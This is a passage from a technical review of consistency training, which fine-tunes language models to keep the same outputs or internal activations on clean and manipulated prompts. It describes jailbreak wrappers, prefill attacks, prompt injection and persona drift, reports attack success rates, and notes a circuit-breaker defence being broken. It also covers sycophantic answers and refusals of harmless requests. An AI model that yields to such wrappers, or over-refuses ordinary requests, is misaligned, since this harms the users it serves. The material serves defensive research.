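# Training language models to keep the same internal activations on clean and manipulated prompts: methods, results and failures

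## Manipulated prompts and the idea of matching the clean case

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model to behave the same way on prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. Models often lack this consistency. For example, a model that answers a plain question correctly may get it wrong when the prompt includes a user's mistaken opinion, and a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the same request is part of a role-play. Some versions of the training make the model's output consistent, while others make its internal activations consistent, meaning the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

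If a multiple-choice question asks what 2 + 2 is, with 5 as option A and 4 as option B, a capable model picks B. A user might ask the same question after saying that they like answer A. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models from Google's Gemma and Gemini families on pairs of prompts like these. The correct answer is the same in both prompts, but the remark has a large effect on some models. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided that answer only 48.9 percent of the time.

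The plain question is the clean prompt, the version with the user's remark is the wrapped prompt, and the remark is the wrapper. A matching defence trains the model to treat the wrapped prompt as it already treats the clean one, so nobody has to tell the model that the answer is 4. But matching copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, good or bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, stress that a model can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive, just as it can be consistently helpful. To avoid reinforcing bad behaviour, Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data, keeping only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped.

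### The manipulations

A sycophancy cue is text that reveals what the user believes or wants to hear, and sycophancy is the model's tendency to go along with it. A jailbreak wrapper surrounds a harmful request with a framing that gets past the model's refusal training, such as a role to play or a long list of otherwise innocent requests. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for the user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's instructions.

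In a prefill attack, the attacker uses an interface that lets the caller write the opening words of the model's reply, and supplies words of agreement for the model to continue. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied prefills together with two manipulations that build up gradually. In the first, the context holds a series of biographical facts, each harmless alone, that together describe a particular person, and the model starts to answer as that person. With 32 facts about a harmful figure in context, a Gemma model without consistency training took on the figure's identity in 93 percent of its replies when asked who it was. In the second, the user rejects every answer with a neutral message, for up to 20 turns, and Gemma models' replies come to resemble the writing of someone in distress.

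### What the losses read inside a transformer

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a numbered position. It keeps a vector at each position, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads to the vector, then adds the output of its MLP block.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every position it may read from. These weights form a probability distribution, called the head's attention pattern at that token. The query and key matrices determine the pattern, the value matrix determines what information the head carries, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a wider hidden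 state, whose entries behave roughly like detectors for features of the text, and then compresses it back to the original width.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the user's opinion comes before the question, every token of the question can attend to the opinion, so its internal states may differ from those in the clean prompt. If the opinion comes after the question, the same weights produce identical states for the question's tokens in both prompts, and differences can appear only later. A loss on internal states compares the two prompts at matching positions, which are the tokens they share. The wrapper can affect only the matching positions that come after it.

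Much of the research uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to reduce the computing resources that training needs. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices *B* and *A*, and the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 (the rank is the narrow dimension of *B* and *A*), LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Gautam and colleagues add these matrices only to the attention matrices. Switching them off restores the starting model, so one set of weights can supply both the model being trained and the original that the loss compares it with.

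### The general form of a consistency method

Africa and Mani write the objective that all these methods share as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau_1,\tau_2}\left[\, d\big(f_\theta(x,\tau_1),\; f_\theta(x,\tau_2)\big) \right]$$

Here *x* is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, without and with the wrapper. The function *f* selects what must agree, which may be the model's output or an internal state, and θ is the model's parameters. The function *d* measures the disagreement, and the expectation 𝔼 averages it over requests and pairs of presentations. Africa and Mani also treat the "enforcement operator", the way a method produces agreement, as a separate design choice. Some methods in their study fine-tune a model on a selection of its own outputs, without computing a distance between internal states.

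Four methods recur in this literature. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) introduced BCT, the only one that works on outputs. Irpan and colleagues introduced Activation Consistency Training (ACT), and Gautam and colleagues added MLP Consistency Training (MLPCT) and Attention Consistency Training (AttCT).

| Method | What must agree | Measure of disagreement | Where |
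|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | tokens of the answer | cross-entropy | the answer |
| ACT | residual stream | squared distance | matching positions in the prompt |
| MLPCT | hidden states inside the MLP blocks | cosine distance (the angle between two vectors) | matching positions in the prompt |
| AttCT | attention pattern of each head | Jensen–Shannon divergence (a bounded distance between probability distributions) | matching positions in the prompt |

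A model that responds identically to every input would have zero disagreement under the general formula, but it would be useless. The four methods avoid this by using the starting model's behaviour on the clean prompt as a fixed target, so that training changes only the behaviour on the wrapped prompt.

The same technique appears in older work on semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) had a model classify an unlabelled example, held that prediction fixed, and trained the model to give the same prediction for an altered copy. They altered images with standard transformations and text mainly with back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back to produce a paraphrase. With 20 labelled film reviews and a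 large unlabelled set, their classifier had an error rate of 4.20 percent, lower than that of the best earlier model, which was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. Other work of that period added noise to hidden states. Irpan and colleagues also trace their approach to Siamese networks, image models that learn to produce similar activations for different versions of one picture.

The method inherits an assumption from semi-supervised learning, which Xie and colleagues state formally as a requirement that the alteration preserve the correct label. For example, a cropped photograph of a cat still shows a cat. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that realistic alterations make it safe to encourage agreement between the original and the altered example. For a language model, the wrapper must likewise leave the right answer unchanged, and whether it does depends on the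 question. A user's preference for answer A should not change the answer to a sum, but a user's mention of a penicillin allergy should change the answer to a medical question. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, and that they did not test for this exhaustively.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Researchers use BCT as the baseline for newer methods. Chua and colleagues designed it to address a problem with chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. When a prompt hinted at a wrong answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo often argued for that answer without mentioning the hint, so readers could not tell from the reasoning what had influenced the answer.

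The procedure is short. The model first answers the clean prompt, and the trainer stores the whole answer, reasoning included, as the target *y*. The trainer then adds the wrapper to the prompt and fine-tunes the model to produce *y* from the wrapped version, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\big)$$

that is, the negative log-probability of each token of the clean answer, given the wrapped prompt and the part of the answer that comes before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusual source of targets. Nothing in it requires a correct answer from a human, and nothing constrains the internal states, which may change in any way that yields the right tokens.

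Chua and colleagues chose the suggested answer at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to contradict the user. They trained on 10,000 wrapped prompts, half with written reasoning and half without, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions that the same model had answered, to preserve its ability to follow instructions. They also trained a control model on clean prompts with its own clean answers. Any gain in the control comes from further fine-tuning on the model's own text, not from pairing wrapped prompts with clean answers.

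The model generates its own training targets, so a developer can produce new ones for each new model. Irpan and colleagues contrast this with fixed fine-tuning datasets, which become outdated in two ways. Under specification staleness, the developer's guidelines have changed since the responses were written, so the data train the model to follow an outdated policy. Under capability staleness, the responses came from an older, weaker model, and the newer model learns to imitate them. In a post accompanying the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a more straightforward tone in refusals. With a fixed dataset, the developer must regenerate the responses, whereas in consistency training the model learns the new tone from its own answers to clean prompts.

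The first benefit follows from how the method works, but the second is an empirical claim with mixed evidence. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo cut its MMLU accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 percent, while BCT left it at 89.1. In the jailbreak experiments, the stale responses came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation back. The model trained on them answered 87.5 percent of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, compared with 73.1 percent for BCT. On MMLU, training on stale data gave scores 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than BCT for all three models compared. Very old data evidently do harm, but one generation of age seems to matter little. Irpan and colleagues leave open whether the harm comes from the older model's weaker ability or its different writing style.

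### Attack success rate and bias rate

For jailbreaks and injections, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests that Irpan and colleagues combined with jailbreak wrappers, BCT lowered the ASR of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded, which adds some error. Irpan and colleagues labelled 80 responses themselves, picked to include hard cases, and agreed with their judge on 91 percent of them. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the ASR means little without a measure of how often the model still answers harmless requests.

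Sycophancy needs a different measure, because a model sometimes picks the suggested wrong answer with no suggestion at all. The bias rate, which Chua and colleagues call the biased reasoning rate (BRR), subtracts these cases:

$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{suggested wrong answer} \mid \text{wrapped}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{clean})$$

Suppose that on 100 questions a model picks a particular wrong answer 10 times when nobody suggests it and 50 times when the user does. Its BRR is the difference, 40 points. If training lowers the count with the suggestion to 18 and leaves the count without it at 10, the BRR falls to 8 points. The BRR ratio is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before, which here is 8/40, or 0.2.

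BCT lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's BRR for suggested answers from 23 to 3 percent on question sets not used in training. The control lowered it to 16 percent, so about a third of the improvement came from additional fine-tuning alone. More surprisingly, BCT also lowered the average BRR on eight biases absent from the training data, including misleading worked examples and irrelevant facts, from 43 to 27 percent, compared with 38 percent for the control. Using varied wrappers considerably improved the results on these untrained biases. Chua and colleagues trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion and got an average BRR ratio of 0.63, compared with 0.80 when they used a single wording.

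BCT's benefits did not extend to consistency across paraphrases of the same question or to positional bias, in which a model judges two texts differently when they swap places. The rate of positional bias was 51 percent before training and 49 percent after, compared with 48 percent for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that with positional bias, the model had no biasing text to learn to ignore. Training against this bias directly is also difficult, because BCT needs a prompt without the bias, and two texts always have to appear in some order.

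## Matching the residual stream

BCT constrains only what the model writes. Before designing a loss on internal states, Irpan and colleagues tested whether giving a model the clean states would stop it from following the user's opinion. They used activation patching, which copies a network's saved internal states from one input into its run on another. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a plain MMLU question and saved the residual stream. Then they ran it on the same question with a suggested wrong answer, replaced its states over the prompt with the saved ones, and let it write its answer without further intervention.

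Patching in the clean states at all layers made the model avoid the suggested answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without patching and 65 percent with patching only at layer 20. Patching a single layer leaves the influence of the user's remark in the earlier layers, where the answer tokens can still pick it up because they attend to the prompt in every layer. Irpan and colleagues concluded that a consistency loss should cover all layers.

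The figure of 86 percent is probably close to the maximum. Gemma 2 2B gets 39 percent of plain MMLU questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If its errors are spread evenly among those options, it would pick the suggested answer about 13 percent of the time even without the suggestion, and so avoid it about 87 percent of the time. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14 percent to factual errors or to answer tokens that attend to the user's remark after patching has stopped. On this rough estimate, factual errors account for nearly all of it.

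Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Testing whether they are necessary requires copying corrupted states into a clean run. The patching result was therefore a good reason to try matching activations, but it left open whether a model could resist sycophancy with quite different activations. This later turned out to be possible, since BCT reduces sycophancy while moving the activations on the two prompts further apart.

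It is unclear which positions the experiment patched. The paper's text describes a patch over all token positions of both prompts, with left padding to make them equally long. A figure caption in the same paper and the accompanying post by Irpan and colleagues limit the patch to the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. In that case, the user's remark keeps its own states, and the answer tokens can attend to them directly.

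Patching is not a usable defence because it needs the clean prompt, and a deployed model receives only the wrapped one. ACT therefore trains the model to produce the clean states from the wrapped prompt alone.

### The loss

For one pair of prompts, the ACT loss is

$$\ell(p_{\text{wrapped}}, p_{\text{clean}} \mid \theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big)\right\|^2\right]$$

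The vector *h* is the residual stream after layer *l* at matching position *t*. The first *h* comes from the model in training, with current parameters θ, run on the wrapped prompt. The second *h* is the reference and comes from the frozen starting model, with parameters θ_init, run on the clean prompt. The double bars with the exponent 2 denote the squared distance between the two vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The expectation 𝔼 is an unweighted average over all layers and all matching positions.

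Here sg stands for stop-gradient, which holds the bracketed term constant when computing weight updates. Without it, training could also reduce the distance by moving the clean states towards the wrapped ones, which would teach the model to treat a plain question as if the user had voiced an opinion.

A toy model with two layers, two matching tokens and a residual stream of only two numbers shows the calculation.

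| Layer | Token | Reference activation | Wrapped activation | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | second | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| 2 | first | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| 2 | second | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | 9 + 16 = 25 |

The four squared distances add up to 34, so the loss is 34/4 = 8.5. Because of the squaring, the second token in layer 2 contributes almost three quarters of the total, and training will push hardest on its state. The gradient of the loss with respect to that state is (1.5, 2), and moving against it brings (4, 5) closer to (1, 1). Training can only move the state by changing weights that other tokens and other prompts also use, and a change in layer 1 also changes the input to layer 2.

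The loss does not use any answer, correct or not, so ACT needs only the prompts and has no stored responses that could become outdated. The loss also takes fairly little compute. The reference activations never change, so a developer can calculate them once and store them, as Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) do in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. Each training step then processes only the wrapped prompt.

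### The loss weight

Irpan and colleagues multiply the activation loss by 0.0001, whereas they give the BCT loss a weight of 1. In the toy case, this reduces the activation loss from 8.5 to 0.00085. They report that a weight of 0.0001 worked well across model sizes, and that even small gradients from an activation loss can greatly change a model's behaviour.

Africa and Mani used the same factor, 0.0001, when they implemented ACT. They explain that activations in their models reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more, and that squared differences between such numbers can overflow the range the hardware represents. A difference of 100 in a single entry adds 10,000 to the squared distance, which the factor reduces to 1. Their loss is probably weaker than that of Irpan and colleagues, because they write it as a mean squared error, which normally averages the squared differences over the entries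 of the vector, while Irpan and colleagues' formula sums them. For a residual stream of 4,096 entries, averaging makes the loss 4,096 times smaller with the same factor.

The factor matters much more when ACT is combined with another loss than when it is the only loss. Irpan and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant factor in front of a single loss should largely cancel out. They also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on ACT and BCT together against jailbreaks. The resulting model had an average ASR of 6.6 percent and answered 75.7 percent of benign requests, almost the same as with BCT alone (5.7 and 75.5 percent). They suspect that the BCT gradient swamped the much smaller ACT gradient, and that a better balance might improve the result.

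### Which tokens the loss compares

In early experiments, Irpan and colleagues found that applying the loss at all token positions "led to divergent behavior", although patching every position apparently did no harm. They give no further detail. One plausible reason is that most positions have no proper counterpart. If the two prompts are aligned at their ends, a word of the wrapper sits opposite padding or an unrelated word of the clean prompt, and the loss trains the model to read one word while representing another. Patching forces such a state on the model for a single run, but training the weights to produce it is likely to damage how they process those words everywhere else.

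The remedy was to compare activations only over the longest suffix the two prompts share. The trainer finds this suffix by moving backwards from the last token of each prompt until the tokens differ. The suffix is never empty, because every prompt ends with the same chat template tokens, which mark where the user's message stops and the model's reply begins.

The suffix's length depends on where the wrapper appears. For example, the clean prompt might be "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5", with a user who favours B.

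| Position of the remark | Wrapped prompt, without the template | Longest shared suffix |
|---|---|---|
| before the question | I think it is B. What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5 | the whole question and the closing template tokens |
| after the question | What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5. I think it is B. | the closing template tokens |

When the remark comes first, stepping backwards through the prompt covers the template, the two options and the question before reaching the remark. The loss therefore applies to the activations at every token of the question, which gives the model a detailed training signal for processing a question that follows an opinion about it.

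When the remark comes last, the backward steps pass through the template and then reach "B." in one prompt and "5" in the other. The question's tokens are the same in both prompts but fall outside the suffix. Leaving them out loses little, because the remark cannot affect the activations at earlier tokens. However, the whole correction now depends on a few template tokens. These still matter because the model predicts the first token of its reply from the state at the last of them, but they carry no separate information about the options or the sum.

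Jailbreaks often leave only a short shared suffix. Role-play framings, for instance, may surround the request and end with a reminder to stay in character. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the suffix rule makes ACT less effective against jailbreaks that insert text at the end, although they found that ACT still reduced them. A jailbreak can also reword the request entirely. Shah and colleagues give an example in which a dangerous request is rewritten as a teacher's question about laboratory safety. At the end, the two versions share only the marker that closes the user's message, the opening of the model's turn and the first tokens of its reasoning. In such cases the suffix is typically about six tokens long.

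### The remaining leak

Even a model with zero loss on the suffix can be influenced by the wrapper. During generation, each new token can attend to any earlier position, including those in the wrapper, and ACT does not constrain the states of the wrapper or the reply. For example, an attention head at the third word of the answer can attend directly to the user's opinion in the wrapper.

Training may close part of this gap indirectly. To save memory, Irpan and colleagues updated only the weights of the attention blocks, so ACT could work only by changing what information moves between tokens. The model uses the same attention weights to process the prompt and the reply. If a head stops attending to a stated opinion while processing the question, it may also do so during the reply, but the loss does not enforce this.

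The leak probably matters more for jailbreaks than for multiple-choice questions, because the model can read the wrapper again with each word it generates. A reply to a harmful request may run to hundreds of words, while the answer to an exam question can be a single letter, which the model chooses almost directly from the corrected states.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained on questions from ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard in which the user prefers a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU. They compared ACT with BCT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ordinary fine-tuning on stale data, in this case answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. DPO trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of one relative to the other. The preferred response was the model's own answer to the clean prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the wrapped prompt. For each method, they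 tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best harmonic mean of sycophancy avoidance and accuracy on validation data.

In each cell, the first number is the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer, and the second is its accuracy on plain MMLU questions.

| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
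| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

On the four Gemma models, ACT raised sycophancy avoidance by 11 to 15 points, and ACT and BCT never differed by more than 2.4 points. DPO worked best on the smallest model but left Gemini 13 points more sycophantic than before training.

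ACT left Gemini 2.5 Flash no better overall and perhaps slightly worse. Avoidance rose by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. The combined score that Irpan and colleagues used to choose between runs fell from 0.881 to 0.872 with ACT and rose to 0.892 with BCT.

After ACT, MMLU accuracy rose in three of the five models and fell in the other two, by 2.4 points in Gemma 2 2B and 2.5 in Gemini. Irpan and colleagues describe this as an increase, which they find interesting because ACT never shows the model an answer. BCT had higher accuracy than ACT in three of the five models and reduced accuracy only in Gemini, by 1.2 points, although they write that ACT tended to have smaller side effects on MMLU.

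In Gemma 2 2B, patching raised avoidance by 37 points and ACT raised it by 15, about two fifths as much. Since patching gives a measure of how much ACT could have achieved, the trained model evidently falls well short of having the clean states. Either it cannot reproduce them on new questions or its answer still draws on the user's remark. Gautam and colleagues later got a stronger effect from ACT, reducing average BRR on MMLU questions to about 3 percent of its original value across five open models.

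Irpan and colleagues also tested ACT while updating the weights in only the second half of Gemma 2 2B, the later layers, which interpretability research associates with more abstract concepts. Avoidance fell from 64.0 to 60.0 percent, MMLU accuracy rose from 58.6 to 60.0 percent, and the combined score fell from 0.612 to 0.600. They take this as evidence that sycophancy does not arise only in the later layers, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals of the two combined scores overlap slightly.

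### Results on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues built the training set from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It had between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily each starting model refused. They measured ASR on ClearHarm and on WildguardTest, where human annotators had checked the jailbreak attempts. The tests included kinds of jailbreak absent from training. The stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family, so there were none for Gemma 2. The table gives the ASR in percent, first on ClearHarm and then on WildguardTest, and lower is better.

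| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 39.2 | 16.9 / 21.9 | 2.1 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 21.3 | not run |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 44.4 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 3.5 / 17.4 | 1.8 / 13.3 | not run |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 51.4 | 72.4 / 43.2 | 33.7 / 20.3 | 20.8 / 23.6 | 3.9 / 18.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 55.5 | 56.3 / 38.7 | 11.0 / 18.4 | 5.6 / 14.1 | 6.1 / 17.4 |
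| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 47.2 | 52.2 / 24.0 | 2.9 / 8.4 | 3.5 / 8.1 | 11.2 / 13.9 |

ACT lowered every ASR, but always by less than BCT. Shah and colleagues describe BCT's advantage in these experiments as modest, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's ASR on ClearHarm, which was 2.9 percent after BCT and 52.2 percent after ACT. ACT's success depended heavily on the model family. On ClearHarm it removed about 70 to 80 percent of successful attacks on the Gemma 2 models, but only about 20 to 25 percent of those on Gemma 3 and Gemini. Model size does not explain the difference, since the small and large models of each Gemma generation behaved alike. Irpan and colleagues offer no explanation.

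The learning rate probably did not cause the weak result on Gemini, because across all training runs for that model it was hard to reduce the ASR as much with ACT as with BCT. The short suffix cannot be the whole cause either, because Shah and colleagues stopped most jailbreaks in reasoning models with a loss on about six tokens.

The case for ACT depends on how the trained models treat harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues measured this with the benign part of WildJailbreak and with XSTest, a similar benchmark. Each pair of numbers below gives the percentage of requests answered, first on XSTest and then on WildJailbreak, and higher is better.

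| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT | DPO | Stale data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8 / 95.2 | 69.8 / 93.3 | 67.4 / 92.2 | 64.0 / 88.6 | not run |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4 / 93.3 | 75.6 / 95.2 | 72.1 / 90.5 | 73.3 / 88.5 | not run |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 / 98.1 | 89.5 / 100.0 | 86.0 / 92.4 | 86.0 / 91.4 | 83.7 / 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.0 / 97.1 | 94.2 / 100.0 | 93.0 / 89.4 | 86.0 / 76.2 | 83.3 / 69.9 |
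| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5 / 98.1 | 81.4 / 95.2 | 77.9 / 73.1 | 83.7 / 63.8 | 82.6 / 87.5 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had "virtually no impact on benign refusals". This fits the Gemma models, which answered about as many harmless requests as before, and sometimes slightly more, better than it fits Gemini, which went from answering 89.5 percent of XSTest requests to 81.4 percent. Gemini's drop, a difference of seven requests out of 86, may be chance. The automated judge was also less reliable on harmless requests than on harmful ones, agreeing with the researchers' own labels on 79 percent of 104 deliberately difficult cases. There is too little evidence to tell whether ACT makes Gemini refuse more harmless requests.

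BCT and DPO reduced helpfulness more, particularly on WildJailbreak. Part of BCT's reduction on Gemini came from how Irpan and colleagues selected runs, because other settings kept more helpfulness but were somewhat less safe. Developers would normally add training data to prevent over-refusal, but none of the methods included any.

Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT gives the model a detector of unsafe requests that misses many jailbreaks but rarely flags a harmless request. Gemini tended to refuse outright after BCT, while after ACT it explained its refusals more fully and more often played along with a role while withholding the dangerous information. Irpan and colleagues suggest that training on specific output tokens makes responses more uniform, whereas matching activations allows more variety.

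### Related defences that act on hidden states

Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, introduced, also train on internal states but push them in the opposite direction. ACT pulls the states on a wrapped prompt towards a good reference, while circuit breakers push the states on harmful text away from where they were. The method uses two losses:

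$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \left\| h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \right\|_2$$

On harmful examples *x_s*, the first loss falls until the new state is at right angles to the original one. It cannot fall further because the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss does not specify what the new state should mean, so the model may refuse or produce nonsense. On ordinary examples *x_r*, the second loss keeps the new states close to the original ones, much as ACT does with its reference. Zou and colleagues lowered the average ASR of Llama 3 8B over a range of attacks from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no drop in general benchmark scores. But *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports an ASR of 100 percent after a few changes to an attack that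 alters the model's input vectors directly. This attack needs access to the model's internals, so the result does not show that text prompts would work as well, but it does suggest that the original robustness claims were too optimistic.

Latent adversarial training uses hidden states as the place to attack the model during training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as a contest:

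$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The first part of the network, *f*, turns the input into a hidden state, and the rest, *g*, turns that state into an output. An inner search finds the disturbance δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the error, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the right output *y*. ACT instead varies the prompt and requires the hidden state to stay the same. It avoids the compute-heavy inner search but needs examples of the wrappers it is meant to resist, whereas the disturbances can stand in for attacks nobody has thought of. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) narrowed the search to disturbances that produce a particular harmful reply. They applied these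 disturbances to the residual stream at the prompt's positions, in four layers spread through the network. On Llama 3 8B, refusal training alone reduced the success rate of prefill attacks from 48.8 to 13.5 percent. Adding disturbances to both the input vectors and the hidden states reduced it to 6.8 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8 to 61.3 percent.

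## Matching MLP states and attention patterns

ACT compares the residual stream, where the outputs of all attention heads and MLP blocks accumulate. Gautam and colleagues' two methods instead compare quantities inside those components. MLPCT compares MLP hidden states, and AttCT compares attention patterns. Both methods otherwise use the same procedure. The trainer records the reference with the LoRA matrices switched off, runs the wrapped prompt with them switched on, and updates only these matrices to reduce the average difference across all layers.

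The paper and a post about it by Gautam, Shah and colleagues differ on which tokens the trainer compares. The paper describes aligning the shared text by character position, while the post describes using the longest common token suffix, as ACT does. If the user's remark comes before the question, both rules select nearly the same tokens. If it comes after, character alignment also includes the question, which the remark cannot affect. At the start of training, the question's tokens therefore add only zeros to the average, diluting the signal from the few template tokens after the remark.

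### The MLP loss

The models in these experiments use MLP blocks with two input matrices, called gate and up. For the vector *x* that the block reads at one position, the hidden state in layer ℓ is

$$h^{(\ell)}(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(W_{\text{gate}}^{(\ell)}x\big) \odot W_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}x$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. If a feature's gate value is 4 and its up value is 0.5, its entry in the hidden state is about 1.96. If the gate value is −4 instead, the entry is about −0.04, and the feature is practically off. MLPCT compares these hidden states before the block compresses them back to the width of the residual stream.

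The loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states, averaged over the *n* matching positions and the *L* layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{(\ell)}_t,\, \tilde h^{(\ell)}_t\big)\Big), \qquad \cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

*h* is the reference state and *h̃* is the state on the wrapped prompt. The table below shows this calculation for a block with three features and a reference of (3, 0, 4). The last column is the squared distance after dividing each vector by its length.

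| State on the wrapped prompt | Cosine distance | Squared distance | Normalised squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4): a weak extra feature | 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |
| (3, 4, 0): one feature replaced by another | 0.64 | 32 | 1.28 |
| (6, 0, 8): the same features, twice as strong | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Cosine distance depends only on which features are active and in what proportion, so doubling the whole state adds no penalty. Plain squared distance penalises doubling almost as heavily as replacing a feature.

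### Why the MLP weights stay frozen

MLP blocks process each position separately, so the wrapper can affect a matching token only through attention, in the same layer or an earlier one. Gautam and colleagues therefore train only the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention heads. They want the model to change how it moves information between positions so that the frozen MLP blocks produce the same activations with and without the wrapper.

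Freezing the blocks also keeps the comparison meaningful, because each entry of the hidden state still responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on the residual stream as before training. If the gate and up matrices could change, training might lower the loss by altering the features, for instance by making a feature respond less to any stated opinion, even where the opinion matters. The experiments don't test this argument, since they never compare freezing the MLP weights with training them.

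### The attention loss

For each head and each matching token, AttCT compares two probability distributions over the tokens that the head reads from. Call the clean pattern *P*, the wrapped pattern *Q*, and their average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

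The AttCT loss averages this over all heads, layers and matching tokens. For example, a head might spread its attention over three tokens of the question on the clean prompt, but on the wrapped prompt give 40 percent of it to the user's remark.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
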